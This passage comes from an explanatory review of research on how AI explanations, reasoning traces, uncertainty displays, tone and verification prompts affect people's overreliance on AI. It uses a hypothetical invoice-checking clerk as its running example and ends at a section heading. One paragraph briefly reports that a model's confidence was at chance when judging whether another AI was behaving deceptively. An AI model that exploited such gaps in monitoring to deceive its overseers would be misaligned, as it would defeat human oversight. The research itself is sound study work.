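All these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, each d′ would have a margin of error of about ±0.35, so chance could explain the difference between any two groups. Palod and colleagues give no p-values for these comparisons.

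If the rates are roughly right, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Compared with people who read traces, people who read both sides rejected about 8 more of every 100 right answers and about 8 more of every 100 wrong ones. Among the clerk's 100 hypothetical verdicts, that would mean rejecting seven more right verdicts to catch one more wrong one. Two-sided explanations are therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict costs the company more than about six times as much as rejecting a right one. This calculation leaves out reading time, which also matters because traces can be very long.

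Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided rationales, even though a different model had written these afterwards. Full traces, the only explanations that R1 itself had produced before answering, got the lowest rating, at 57%.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged only 56% of these answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may be a useful sign that the answer is wrong, much like a rationale that contradicts itself. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

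### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

A system can also present alternatives by showing its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The 122 test questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents, science and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour.

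People working without the two suggestions answered 28.4% of these questions correctly. Those who saw the suggestions answered 38.3% correctly, slightly more than the AI's 37.7%. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right (p = 0.006), but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions the AI got right.

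Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The result shows that two suggestions gave people little help in correcting the AI, but not that the suggestions misled them on average, because people's accuracy on those questions didn't fall. Taking a majority vote also removed most of the benefit, with 35.2% correct for people without suggestions and 38.5% with them.

A second answer can help only if people consider it seriously. Participants tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes relied on a wrong suggestion to save effort.

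A designer might want to show a second answer only when the AI is unsure, since a runner-up is less useful when the first answer is almost certainly right. This requires the AI to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored about 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 questions, but every method scored about 0.5 on 306 conversations in which the AI had to judge whether another AI was behaving suspiciously. A designer would therefore have to test the AI's confidence scores on the particular task.

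Poor confidence scores also limited what people and the AI achieved together. Across 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Letting people answer the questions on which the AI was less confident raised accuracy to at most 69.3%, a smaller gain than Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the confidence scores didn't reliably identify those questions.

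Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped on some fact-finding tasks, but the majority vote got none of the deception questions right. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI might ask people about the gardening advice but not whether the assistant was being deceptive. Two-sided explanations could also address the wrong question. If the clerk has to decide whether an invoice complies with a contract, arguments about whether the price is reasonable may be sound but irrelevant.

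### Explaining the difference from the user's answer

People who ask why often have an alternative in mind. A doctor who asks why an AI recommends one drug may want to know why it didn't recommend the drug they would have prescribed. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI chose one option instead of another. Researchers call the chosen option the fact and the alternative the foil.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether such explanations teach people more than ordinary ones. They worried that people who rely on AI may stop developing the skills needed to notice its mistakes. They cite a study by Rinta-Kahila and others of a firm where employees' loss of skills became apparent only when its accounting software was discontinued after years of use.

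In their system, one model recommends an answer and another predicts what a typical person would choose. A third component finds the points on which the two choices differ, and an LLM turns those points into prose. The second model distinguishes the system from many earlier ones, which used the AI's next-ranked option as the foil. A person might not have considered that option.

The 628 participants recommended exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoyed indoor group activities. The ordinary explanation listed everything that made pilates suitable for her. According to the contrastive one, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It left out the ways in which the two exercises suited her equally.

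Some participants worked without AI and some saw the ordinary explanation. The other three groups saw contrastive explanations, with the foil predicted by the model, picked at random, or taken from the participant's own initial answer.

Explanations that used the predicted foil improved people's unaided performance on the task significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. People also seemed to learn more from them than from explanations with a random foil, but that difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own answer first, instead of predicting it, didn't clearly improve learning or accuracy. Participants whose choice the system had predicted felt more competent and more in control.

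Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, and an expert had helped define what made an exercise suitable. Predicting what people will think may be harder in a field where experienced workers make different mistakes from beginners. The system used one prediction for everyone, and the researchers suggest personal predictions might work better.

For the clerk, such an explanation might read: "Many people would reject this invoice because $140 is above the $120 cap. But clause 7.2 allows $160 for work after 6 p.m., and this job started at 7." If the AI is right, the clerk learns about an exception that will apply to later invoices. The explanation also reduces the disagreement to two things the clerk can check, the wording of the clause and the starting time.

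A contrastive explanation is risky because it still supports the AI's answer. Miller groups this type of explanation with Bluster, as a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation. If the job had really started at 11 a.m., the explanation would have given the clerk reasons to reject the belief that would have led to the right decision. The screen should therefore show the clause and the supplier's time sheet beside the explanation. Otherwise the clerk might learn a false rule and apply it to other invoices.

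### A convincing case against a right answer

Two-sided explanations have the opposite problem, because a well-written argument against a correct answer may lead people to reject it. The hypothetical AI is right about 85 invoices in 100, so if it argued against every verdict, most of those arguments would be against correct verdicts.

There is some evidence that people doubt right answers more after a two-sided explanation than after a one-sided one. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 75% of right answers after a one-sided rationale and 68% after a two-sided explanation, but only 61% with no explanation.

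The effect may depend on what users already know. Participants had said before seeing each answer whether they knew how to solve the problem:

| What people said about the problem | Judgement accuracy, answer only | Judgement accuracy, two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They knew the answer | 80% | 62% |
| They might solve it with more time | 47% | 64% |
| They couldn't solve it | 47% | 57% |

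People who thought they knew the answer did worse with a two-sided explanation, while the others did better. These groups are even smaller than those in the main comparison, so the pattern only justifies testing experienced and inexperienced users separately. If it holds, an experienced clerk should be able to turn the arguments off.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Si and colleagues found that showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but Jain and colleagues found that people were no more accurate with two opposing AI arguments than with no help.

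The quality of the objections may matter more than whether the explanation includes any. Palod and colleagues asked the model for reasons each answer might be wrong, whether or not it had found a mistake. For one calculus problem the AI had solved correctly, the model's objections were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or get a sign wrong and arrive at a different option. The AI had made neither mistake, but a reader who can't do the calculus has no way of knowing that.

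An objection that could appear beside any answer has a weight of evidence of zero. Objections are more useful if the AI raises them only when it can quote a conflicting passage. If such objections were as diagnostic as the mismatches the hypothetical clerk found by checking quoted clauses, their weight would be about +0.9.

| Invented example | Case against the verdict "Complies" |
|---|---|
| Could appear on any invoice | "The AI may have misread the rate, or another clause may apply." |
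| Points to something the clerk can check | "Clause 7.2 caps electricians at $120 an hour. Line 3 charges $140." |
| The AI found no conflict | "No conflicting clause found in the contract or its two amendments." |

The third message is better than an invented objection, but it shouldn't reassure the clerk too much, because the AI may have missed a clause.

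## Length, detail and tone

After deciding what an explanation should contain, a designer still has to decide how much of it to show and how to word it. LLMs tend to write long explanations in polished, friendly prose. The extra text may include a fact that reveals a mistake, but it may also just make the answer look well supported.

### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate how likely answers from three LLMs were to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.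 All three models are now several generations old.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read ordinary explanations. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer. Participants never saw this probability. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

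| Answers from | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (exam questions) | 10 points | 26 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 (exam questions) | 15 points | 29 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, small version (trivia) | 14 points | 17 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people's estimates were off by more than 25 percentage points, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. On trivia, their estimates were nearly as well calibrated as the model's. But in all three cases, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the signal detection model, an AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and one of 0.75 to about 0.95. The explanations were a poor guide to the models' mistakes, even though the models' hidden probabilities predicted those mistakes fairly well.

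The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each explanation opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in one of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were single sentences of about nine words that gave no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so long explanations were no more likely than shorter ones to accompany a right answer.

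People were more confident in an answer after a short explanation than after a sentence with no explanation, and most confident after a long explanation. But they didn't get better at spotting mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one.

Both scores are low partly because the researchers paired confident and doubtful wording with answers at random, which would make a small benefit of length hard to see. The participants also knew little about the subjects. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They could check little of a longer explanation against their own knowledge, so the result may not hold for experts.

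### Why length might look like competence

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a clue to accuracy. They point to a similar bias in peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even when the content is the same. Length is of some use in judging human colleagues' answers, because someone who can explain an answer at length has usually worked on it, but it is of little use with an LLM, which can produce 100 words about a guess as easily as about a fact.

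Fluent writing may have the same effect, but the experiment didn't vary fluency, and the evidence for it is weaker. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Mayerhofer and others in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said it was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". But people don't always know what persuaded them, and a chatbot differs from a search engine in many other ways.

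Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize two reasons why models write so convincingly about answers they are likely to have got wrong, but they tested neither. One is training on human ratings, which also makes the models' replies long. The other is that a model writes one word or word fragment at a time, each chosen to fit the text before it, so once it has written an answer, the text most likely to follow is text that supports it.

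### Words that carry information

The opening words of an explanation strongly affected people's confidence in it. Confidence was highest after "I am sure" and lowest after "I am not sure", whichever model had written the explanation. To see whether such wording could help people catch mistakes, the researchers reanalysed only the judgements in which it happened to match the model's hidden confidence. For these judgements, AUROC, a measure of how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary explanations.

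That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" using the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, up from 0.59. A few words that depended on how likely the answer was to be right helped people more than an extra 50 or 100 words unrelated to that likelihood.

People's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because those who doubted the model had no better answer to give. The hypothetical clerk, however, can check the AI's verdict by reading the contract. Opening a verdict with "I am not sure" would help the clerk choose which contracts to read, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong about contracts.

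Designers should be careful about how they add doubt to an explanation. The researchers' prompts told the models to give reasons for being unsure, whether or not there were any. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but when prompted to express doubt, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models only reworded their explanations to sound more or less certain, and participants' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones improved by a similar amount. Designers can therefore adjust the wording without asking a model to invent objections.

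The exact wording used to express uncertainty may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites work by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Uncertainty by answer, step or word

A single phrase about uncertainty covers the whole answer, although an LLM's uncertainty may vary between parts of it. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether giving finer detail about uncertainty helps. Their 192 participants, none of whom had a medical job, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions using prepared LLM answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web.

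One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
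| No uncertainty information | 83% | 52% | 66% | 0.90 |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% | 0.87 |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% | 1.02 |

The d′ values are calculated from the agreement rates. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

Red shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the shading mostly made people more willing to accept answers. The shading showed how improbable each word was when the model chose it, not how likely a claim was to be false. A model may give "roughly" and "about" similar probabilities, then give the wrong drug name a high one. An answer with little red shading can therefore look as if it has been checked. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, while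 others found it distracting.

Showing scores for each step in a diagram had a different effect. People who saw the diagram opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. That is a risk, but the drop in searching was at least partly selective. People who saw the diagram searched on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, which matches the other group's overall rate. However, these searches didn't protect them from errors, since they agreed with wrong answers just as often as the other group did.

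The bar, diagram and shading also looked different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The researchers chose these differences to imitate real products. They also left the scores uncorrected, although LLMs are often overconfident, and better scores might have helped more. The difficulty of the questions also limited how much any display could help. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

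### When more detail helps

The evidence so far favours saying less, but two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found the opposite. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. The other used the spelling and grammar task described earlier. Participants in both saw an AI's suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

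Partial and full explanations both reduced overreliance, but full ones reduced it more. The researchers had expected partial explanations to make people think, because they leave something to work out. People who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited most from the explanations.

These participants could check the AI's output, unlike people judging unfamiliar exam or medical questions. Anyone can add up the lengths along a path, and most adults know enough grammar to judge a correction once they see it. This suggests that added detail helps when it exposes errors and harms when it only makes the AI look as if it has done a lot of work. The next table compares this rule with results from this section and earlier ones.

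| Detail added | Could users see an error in it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A path drawn on a hard maze | Yes, wrong paths crossed walls | Less overreliance |
| The same path as written directions | Only by tracing it themselves | No clear benefit |
| A full explanation of a path or correction, instead of a partial one | Probably, by adding lengths or applying rules | Less overreliance |
| A longer explanation of an exam or trivia answer | Seldom, without knowing the subject | More confidence, no better discrimination |
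| Shading on uncertain words | Not reliably | More agreement with right and wrong answers |
| An AI's reasoning and ratings, added to quotations | Seldom, because the reasoning supported the rating | Lower accuracy when the AI was wrong |

The two maze results from Vasconcelos and colleagues are the most informative pair because the drawing and the directions gave the same path, but the drawing was much easier to check.

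The rule fits all six rows, but this is weak support, because the middle column is a judgement made with the results already known. An earlier result that isn't in the table fits less well. On the hard JEE-Bench problems, readers of long reasoning traces told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as readers of shorter explanations, though chance could explain the differences. Perhaps readers can sometimes see confusion in a long trace that a tidy summary would leave out. If so, the result fits the rule, but only because "exposing errors" is vague enough to include almost anything that works.

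A fairer test would vary length and content separately. An evaluator could write four explanations for each of the clerk's invoices, with or without the fact that decides the verdict, and with or without 100 words of padding. If the rule is right, the deciding fact should raise the clerk's d′, while the padding should make the clerk accept more verdicts, whether right or wrong.

It is also unclear how far this extends to longer work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions with a right and a wrong option. In a report or an essay, an accurate detail can still lead the reader to emphasize the wrong point.

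### A friendly tone

A chatbot's tone can change without changing the facts it gives. In the experiment where Yazan and colleagues recorded the web pages people visited, each participant used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words. It opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants were more likely to agree with it if it was warm (p = 0.030). Their estimated odds of agreeing were about twice as high, so someone who would otherwise accept half of all wrong answers would accept about two thirds. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people to trust the chatbot when they are uncertain, mainly when the chatbot is wrong.

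Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that warmth probably made people more willing to accept any answer. Warmth raised the odds of agreement nearly as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the result for right answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). This explanation is uncertain, because warmth had no significant effect on agreement across all answers (p = 0.077) or on accuracy.

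The warm answers also had an extra introduction and closing line, so length may account for part of the difference. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the study compared two levels of warmth.

Few people seemed to notice the tone. Only seven of the 199 mentioned it when describing how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those seven said it had put them off. Asking users whether a cheerful tone affects their judgement is therefore unlikely to show whether it does. A designer loses little by leaving the cheerful tone out of a screen for checking invoices.

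### Explanations that help and harm at once

An explanation can expose an error and make the AI look competent at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined both effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants classified prices with the help of an AI, and some also saw which features had most influenced its recommendation. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct first answer to follow a wrong recommendation.

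Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches, in which people dropped a right first answer for a wrong recommendation. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on helpful switches, in which people dropped a wrong first answer for a right recommendation.

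The point about responsibility makes sense for routine work. Someone who makes many similar decisions, with little feedback and little to lose from any one of them, already has little reason to check carefully, and has even less if the AI seems answerable for the result.

The researchers controlled only the explanation. They measured trust and responsibility by asking participants, so people who felt less responsible may also have differed in other ways that made them switch. The experiment still gives a reason not to look only at totals. Suppose an explanation lets the clerk catch three wrong verdicts they would otherwise have accepted, but makes them accept two others without checking. The total improves by one, but it doesn't show that a better explanation might have let the clerk catch all five.

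Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough, since it had no significant effect in the experiment on choosing job candidates. A designer can at least delete sentences such as "I have carefully reviewed this invoice", which imply that the AI has already done the clerk's job.

### Cutting a rationale to 40 words

These findings suggest a way to edit an explanation:

1. State the verdict once.
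2. Delete every sentence that could stand unchanged beside the opposite verdict, and keep the fact that decides between them.
3. Add the exact place where the user can check that fact.
4. Name the weakest point, meaning the least certain assumption that would reverse the verdict if it were false.
5. Put everything else behind a click.

Suppose the invented AI gives the clerk this 200-word rationale:

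> I have carefully reviewed this invoice against the service contract and both its amendments, and I am pleased to confirm that it complies. The supplier is an established contractor with a long record of work for the company, and the invoice is clearly laid out, correctly addressed and free of arithmetical errors. Line 3 charges for an electrician for 14 hours at $140 an hour. Rates for electrical work vary with the qualifications required and the urgency of the job, and the contract recognises this by setting out different rates for different circumstances. Under clause 7.2, the standard rate may not exceed $120 an hour, but a higher rate of up to $160 applies to work carried out after 6 p.m. According to the supplier's covering email, the work took place in the evening, so the higher rate applies and the charge falls comfortably within it. The number of hours is reasonable for the replacement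 of a distribution board, which typically involves isolating the supply, removing the old equipment, installing the new board and testing every circuit. Taking all these factors into account, the invoice is consistent with the letter and spirit of the contract, so you can pay it.

The first and last sentences both state the verdict, using 46 words in total. Another 88 words describe the supplier, the layout, rates in general and the steps of the job, and would fit equally well with a verdict of "Does not comply". Only the remaining 66 words are relevant to whether $140 is too much, and they include the assumption that the verdict depends on.

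| Invented example | Edited explanation |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The invoice complies." |
| Deciding fact | "Line 3 charges $140 an hour for an electrician. Clause 7.2 allows $160 after 6 p.m. and $120 before." |
| Where to check it | "Contract, page 31. Time sheet, page 2." |
| Weakest point | "The only evidence of evening work is the supplier's email." |

The edited version has 39 words. For 100 invoices of this kind, the clerk would read about 4,000 words instead of 20,000. The full text of clause 7.2 should stay on the screen beside the explanation, so that the clerk isn't relying on the AI's paraphrase.

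Suppose the clerk opens the time sheet and finds that the electrician worked from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m. on two days. The $120 cap applies before 6 p.m., so it covers ten of the 14 hours, and the verdict is wrong. The long rationale also mentioned the email, but only in its sixth sentence, and as though the email settled the question.

The weakest point is the hardest part to write automatically, because the model may invent a doubt, as it may in a two-sided explanation. The designer can require the model to name a conflicting document or an assumption that no independent document supports, or to list the documents it searched if it finds neither.

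People seldom opened links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so the designer should assume that most clerks will never see text hidden behind a click. The general remarks about electrical work can go there, along with a record of the AI's reasoning for an auditor. An exception to the clause has to be visible without a click because it could change the verdict.

Shorter explanations can also lead clerks to doubt correct verdicts. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, cutting the text lowered people's confidence in answers generally, and if the AI is right about 85 invoices in 100, most of the verdicts a clerk could doubt are correct. Users may also prefer the longer version, so the company should compare how many right and wrong verdicts clerks accept with each version instead of asking which they like.

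## Questions and checks before the user accepts

Even a 40-word explanation doesn't help a clerk who presses "Accept" without reading it. Verification prompts are meant to slow that clerk down. They belong to a wider class of techniques that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), these techniques began in medicine and aviation, with checklists and rules such as considering an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

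The clerk's screen could use any of five kinds:

| Kind of prompt | What the invented clerk has to do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Choose "Complies" or "Does not comply", then see the AI's verdict and keep or change the answer |
| Wait | Look at the invoice for 30 seconds before the verdict appears |
| Ask for the AI's answer | Press "Show verdict", or decide without it |
| Name an assumption | Answer "What does this verdict take for granted about when the electrician worked?" |
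| Say what would make the answer wrong | Answer "What would you have to find for this verdict to be wrong?" |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the first three kinds on people making decisions with AI advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Trust is the Same* that answering first reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, and that people also reported less trust in the AI. However, Ghosh and colleagues note that people often found the most effective prompts frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that let its clerks choose the prompt would therefore probably get a less effective one.

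### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Later experiments on answering first have conflicting results. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and others in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had recorded their own reading first. They also cite one by Green and Chen in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and an AI. In the experiment Spillner and colleagues ran themselves, answering first increased overreliance.

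In that experiment, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, exam record and family background of 15 real students and judged whether each one would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

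Answering before seeing the AI's prediction raised the estimated odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 58% (p = 0.001). Someone who would otherwise have accepted half of the wrong predictions would therefore accept about 61%. Participants who answered first were right 67% of the time in their initial answers. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case became more open to the AI's view. Another explanation is that some people made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its prediction. Someone who has just answered "graduate" has little reason to look again when the AI agrees. The experiment's overreliance rate counts both these shared mistakes and the cases in which the AI changed someone's mind. The result also rests on only four wrong predictions, and participants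 earned £3 regardless of their accuracy.

The experiment also gives designers a reason to test prompts and explanations together, because adding a prompt may change how an explanation works. Reported trust was higher with an explanation than without one when people answered first (3.34 versus 3.20 out of 5), but lower when they saw the prediction immediately (3.09 versus 3.25).

If the hypothetical clerk had to judge every invoice alone before seeing the AI's verdict, the clerk would need to read every contract, and the AI would save no time. A faster version would show the quoted clause beside the charge, ask "Does this invoice comply?" and then reveal the verdict. The clerk would need about 2 minutes per invoice, but the first answer would be less independent because the AI would have chosen the clause.

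### Questions about an AI's plan

Before starting a long task, AI tools often show a plan of the steps they propose to take. Users can read the plan to check whether the AI has understood the request, but they can also approve it without checking. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help people find mistakes in it.

Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of writing: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes and a news summary. For each, GPT-4o had produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the plans, and each mistake carried over into the draft. One plan included an unsuitable step, one left out a necessary step and one added irrelevant steps.

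Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a participant as overrelying if the feedback accepted work that contained a planted mistake. They compared four groups:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked at least one step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. They could select from a list of possible assumptions or write their own.
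- The what-if group (50 people) picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group (59 people) answered both sets of questions, starting with assumptions.
- The control group (60 people) pressed "Proceed".

The only significant difference in overreliance was between the assumptions group, which had the lowest rate, and the what-if group, which had the highest (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the paper's conclusion that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than this comparison supports. No two groups differed significantly in underreliance.

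The assumptions group changed its readiness ratings more often than the control group (p = 0.03). This shows that the questions made people reconsider, but not that their ratings became more accurate, since a person can change a correct rating to a wrong one.

These comparisons treat a participant's answers to different tasks as if they came from different people. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that allowed for repeated answers, the difficulty of each task and participants' attitudes. Its result is in the opposite direction from the main result, although they describe the two as consistent.

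| Prompt | Rank in the simple comparison of accuracy | Accuracy in the regression, as published | Accuracy if the regression counted mistakes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

One of the analyses probably swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The regression ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the simple comparison. It also shows higher accuracy on tasks with planted mistakes than on the others, while the simple comparison showed lower accuracy on them. The last column of the table shows what the regression results would mean if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers.

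Even on this reading, it is unclear whether assumption questions are better than no prompt. The paper reports p = 0.002 for that comparison in one place and p = 0.33 in another, where it corrects for multiple comparisons. The correction it names should have raised 0.002 only to about 0.01. Until somebody reanalyses the data, the safest conclusion is that people did better with assumption questions than with what-if questions.

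Participants rated answering both sets of questions as significantly more helpful than answering either set alone, but answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. The paper also reports that participants found what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, but that difference wasn't significant. They found answering the assumption questions alone less mentally demanding than answering both sets.

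Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. One participant had skimmed the draft about product reviews and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source document. Both kinds of question also sent people back to source material they had barely read. But one participant said the what-if question interrupted their train of thought, and others found the assumption questions redundant when the AI's reasoning was already clear.

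The two prompts also differed in how much information they gave people. GPT-4o had written a list of possible assumptions for each step, while the what-if questions used a fixed template. The assumptions group may have done better because the list included something they had missed, not because naming assumptions is a better exercise. In a real product, such a list could leave out the one assumption that is false.

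### Disclaimers and hidden answers

Chatbots commonly show a much lighter intervention, a line warning that the AI can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs. Each of the 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose about equal amounts of good and bad advice.

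One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the AI might lack the full context. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own. The d′ values are calculated from these rates.

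| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice. With highlighting or a withheld answer, people also followed less of the right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.04). It also added the least reading time.

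This is a surprisingly good result for one sentence of text, but there are reasons to be careful with it. It would not be statistically significant after correcting for the three designs tested. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve that ratio when people estimated the contents of jars, and each person saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time, and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best.

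Withholding the answer had a different effect on the jar task, where people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves. With ordinary advice, 91% moved their estimate at least slightly towards the AI's when this would improve it, and 85% did so when it wouldn't. When the AI withheld its final number, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. Many people apparently decided the calculation wasn't worth doing, and so ignored good advice as well as bad. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people who didn't see the number spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who did.

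Longer warnings can change people's attitude to AI without making them surer about when to use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 384 people a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, each with an example conversation. They had to wait five seconds, then say how important the risk was and whether they already knew about it. Another 116 people saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

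People who had read the cards trusted LLMs for health information less (2.73 out of 5 on average) than those who hadn't (3.13). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about risks in general. But confidence in deciding when to use an LLM was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with more knowledge of AI were more confident after reading the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer.

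Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone accepted wrong answers. Lower trust could lead people to check more, or to ignore good medical information. The comparison also can't show whether the one-line disclaimer has any effect, because everyone without the cards saw it. A training session on how LLMs fail might be worthwhile for the hypothetical clerk, but it wouldn't identify which 15 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

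### Warnings at the moment of decision

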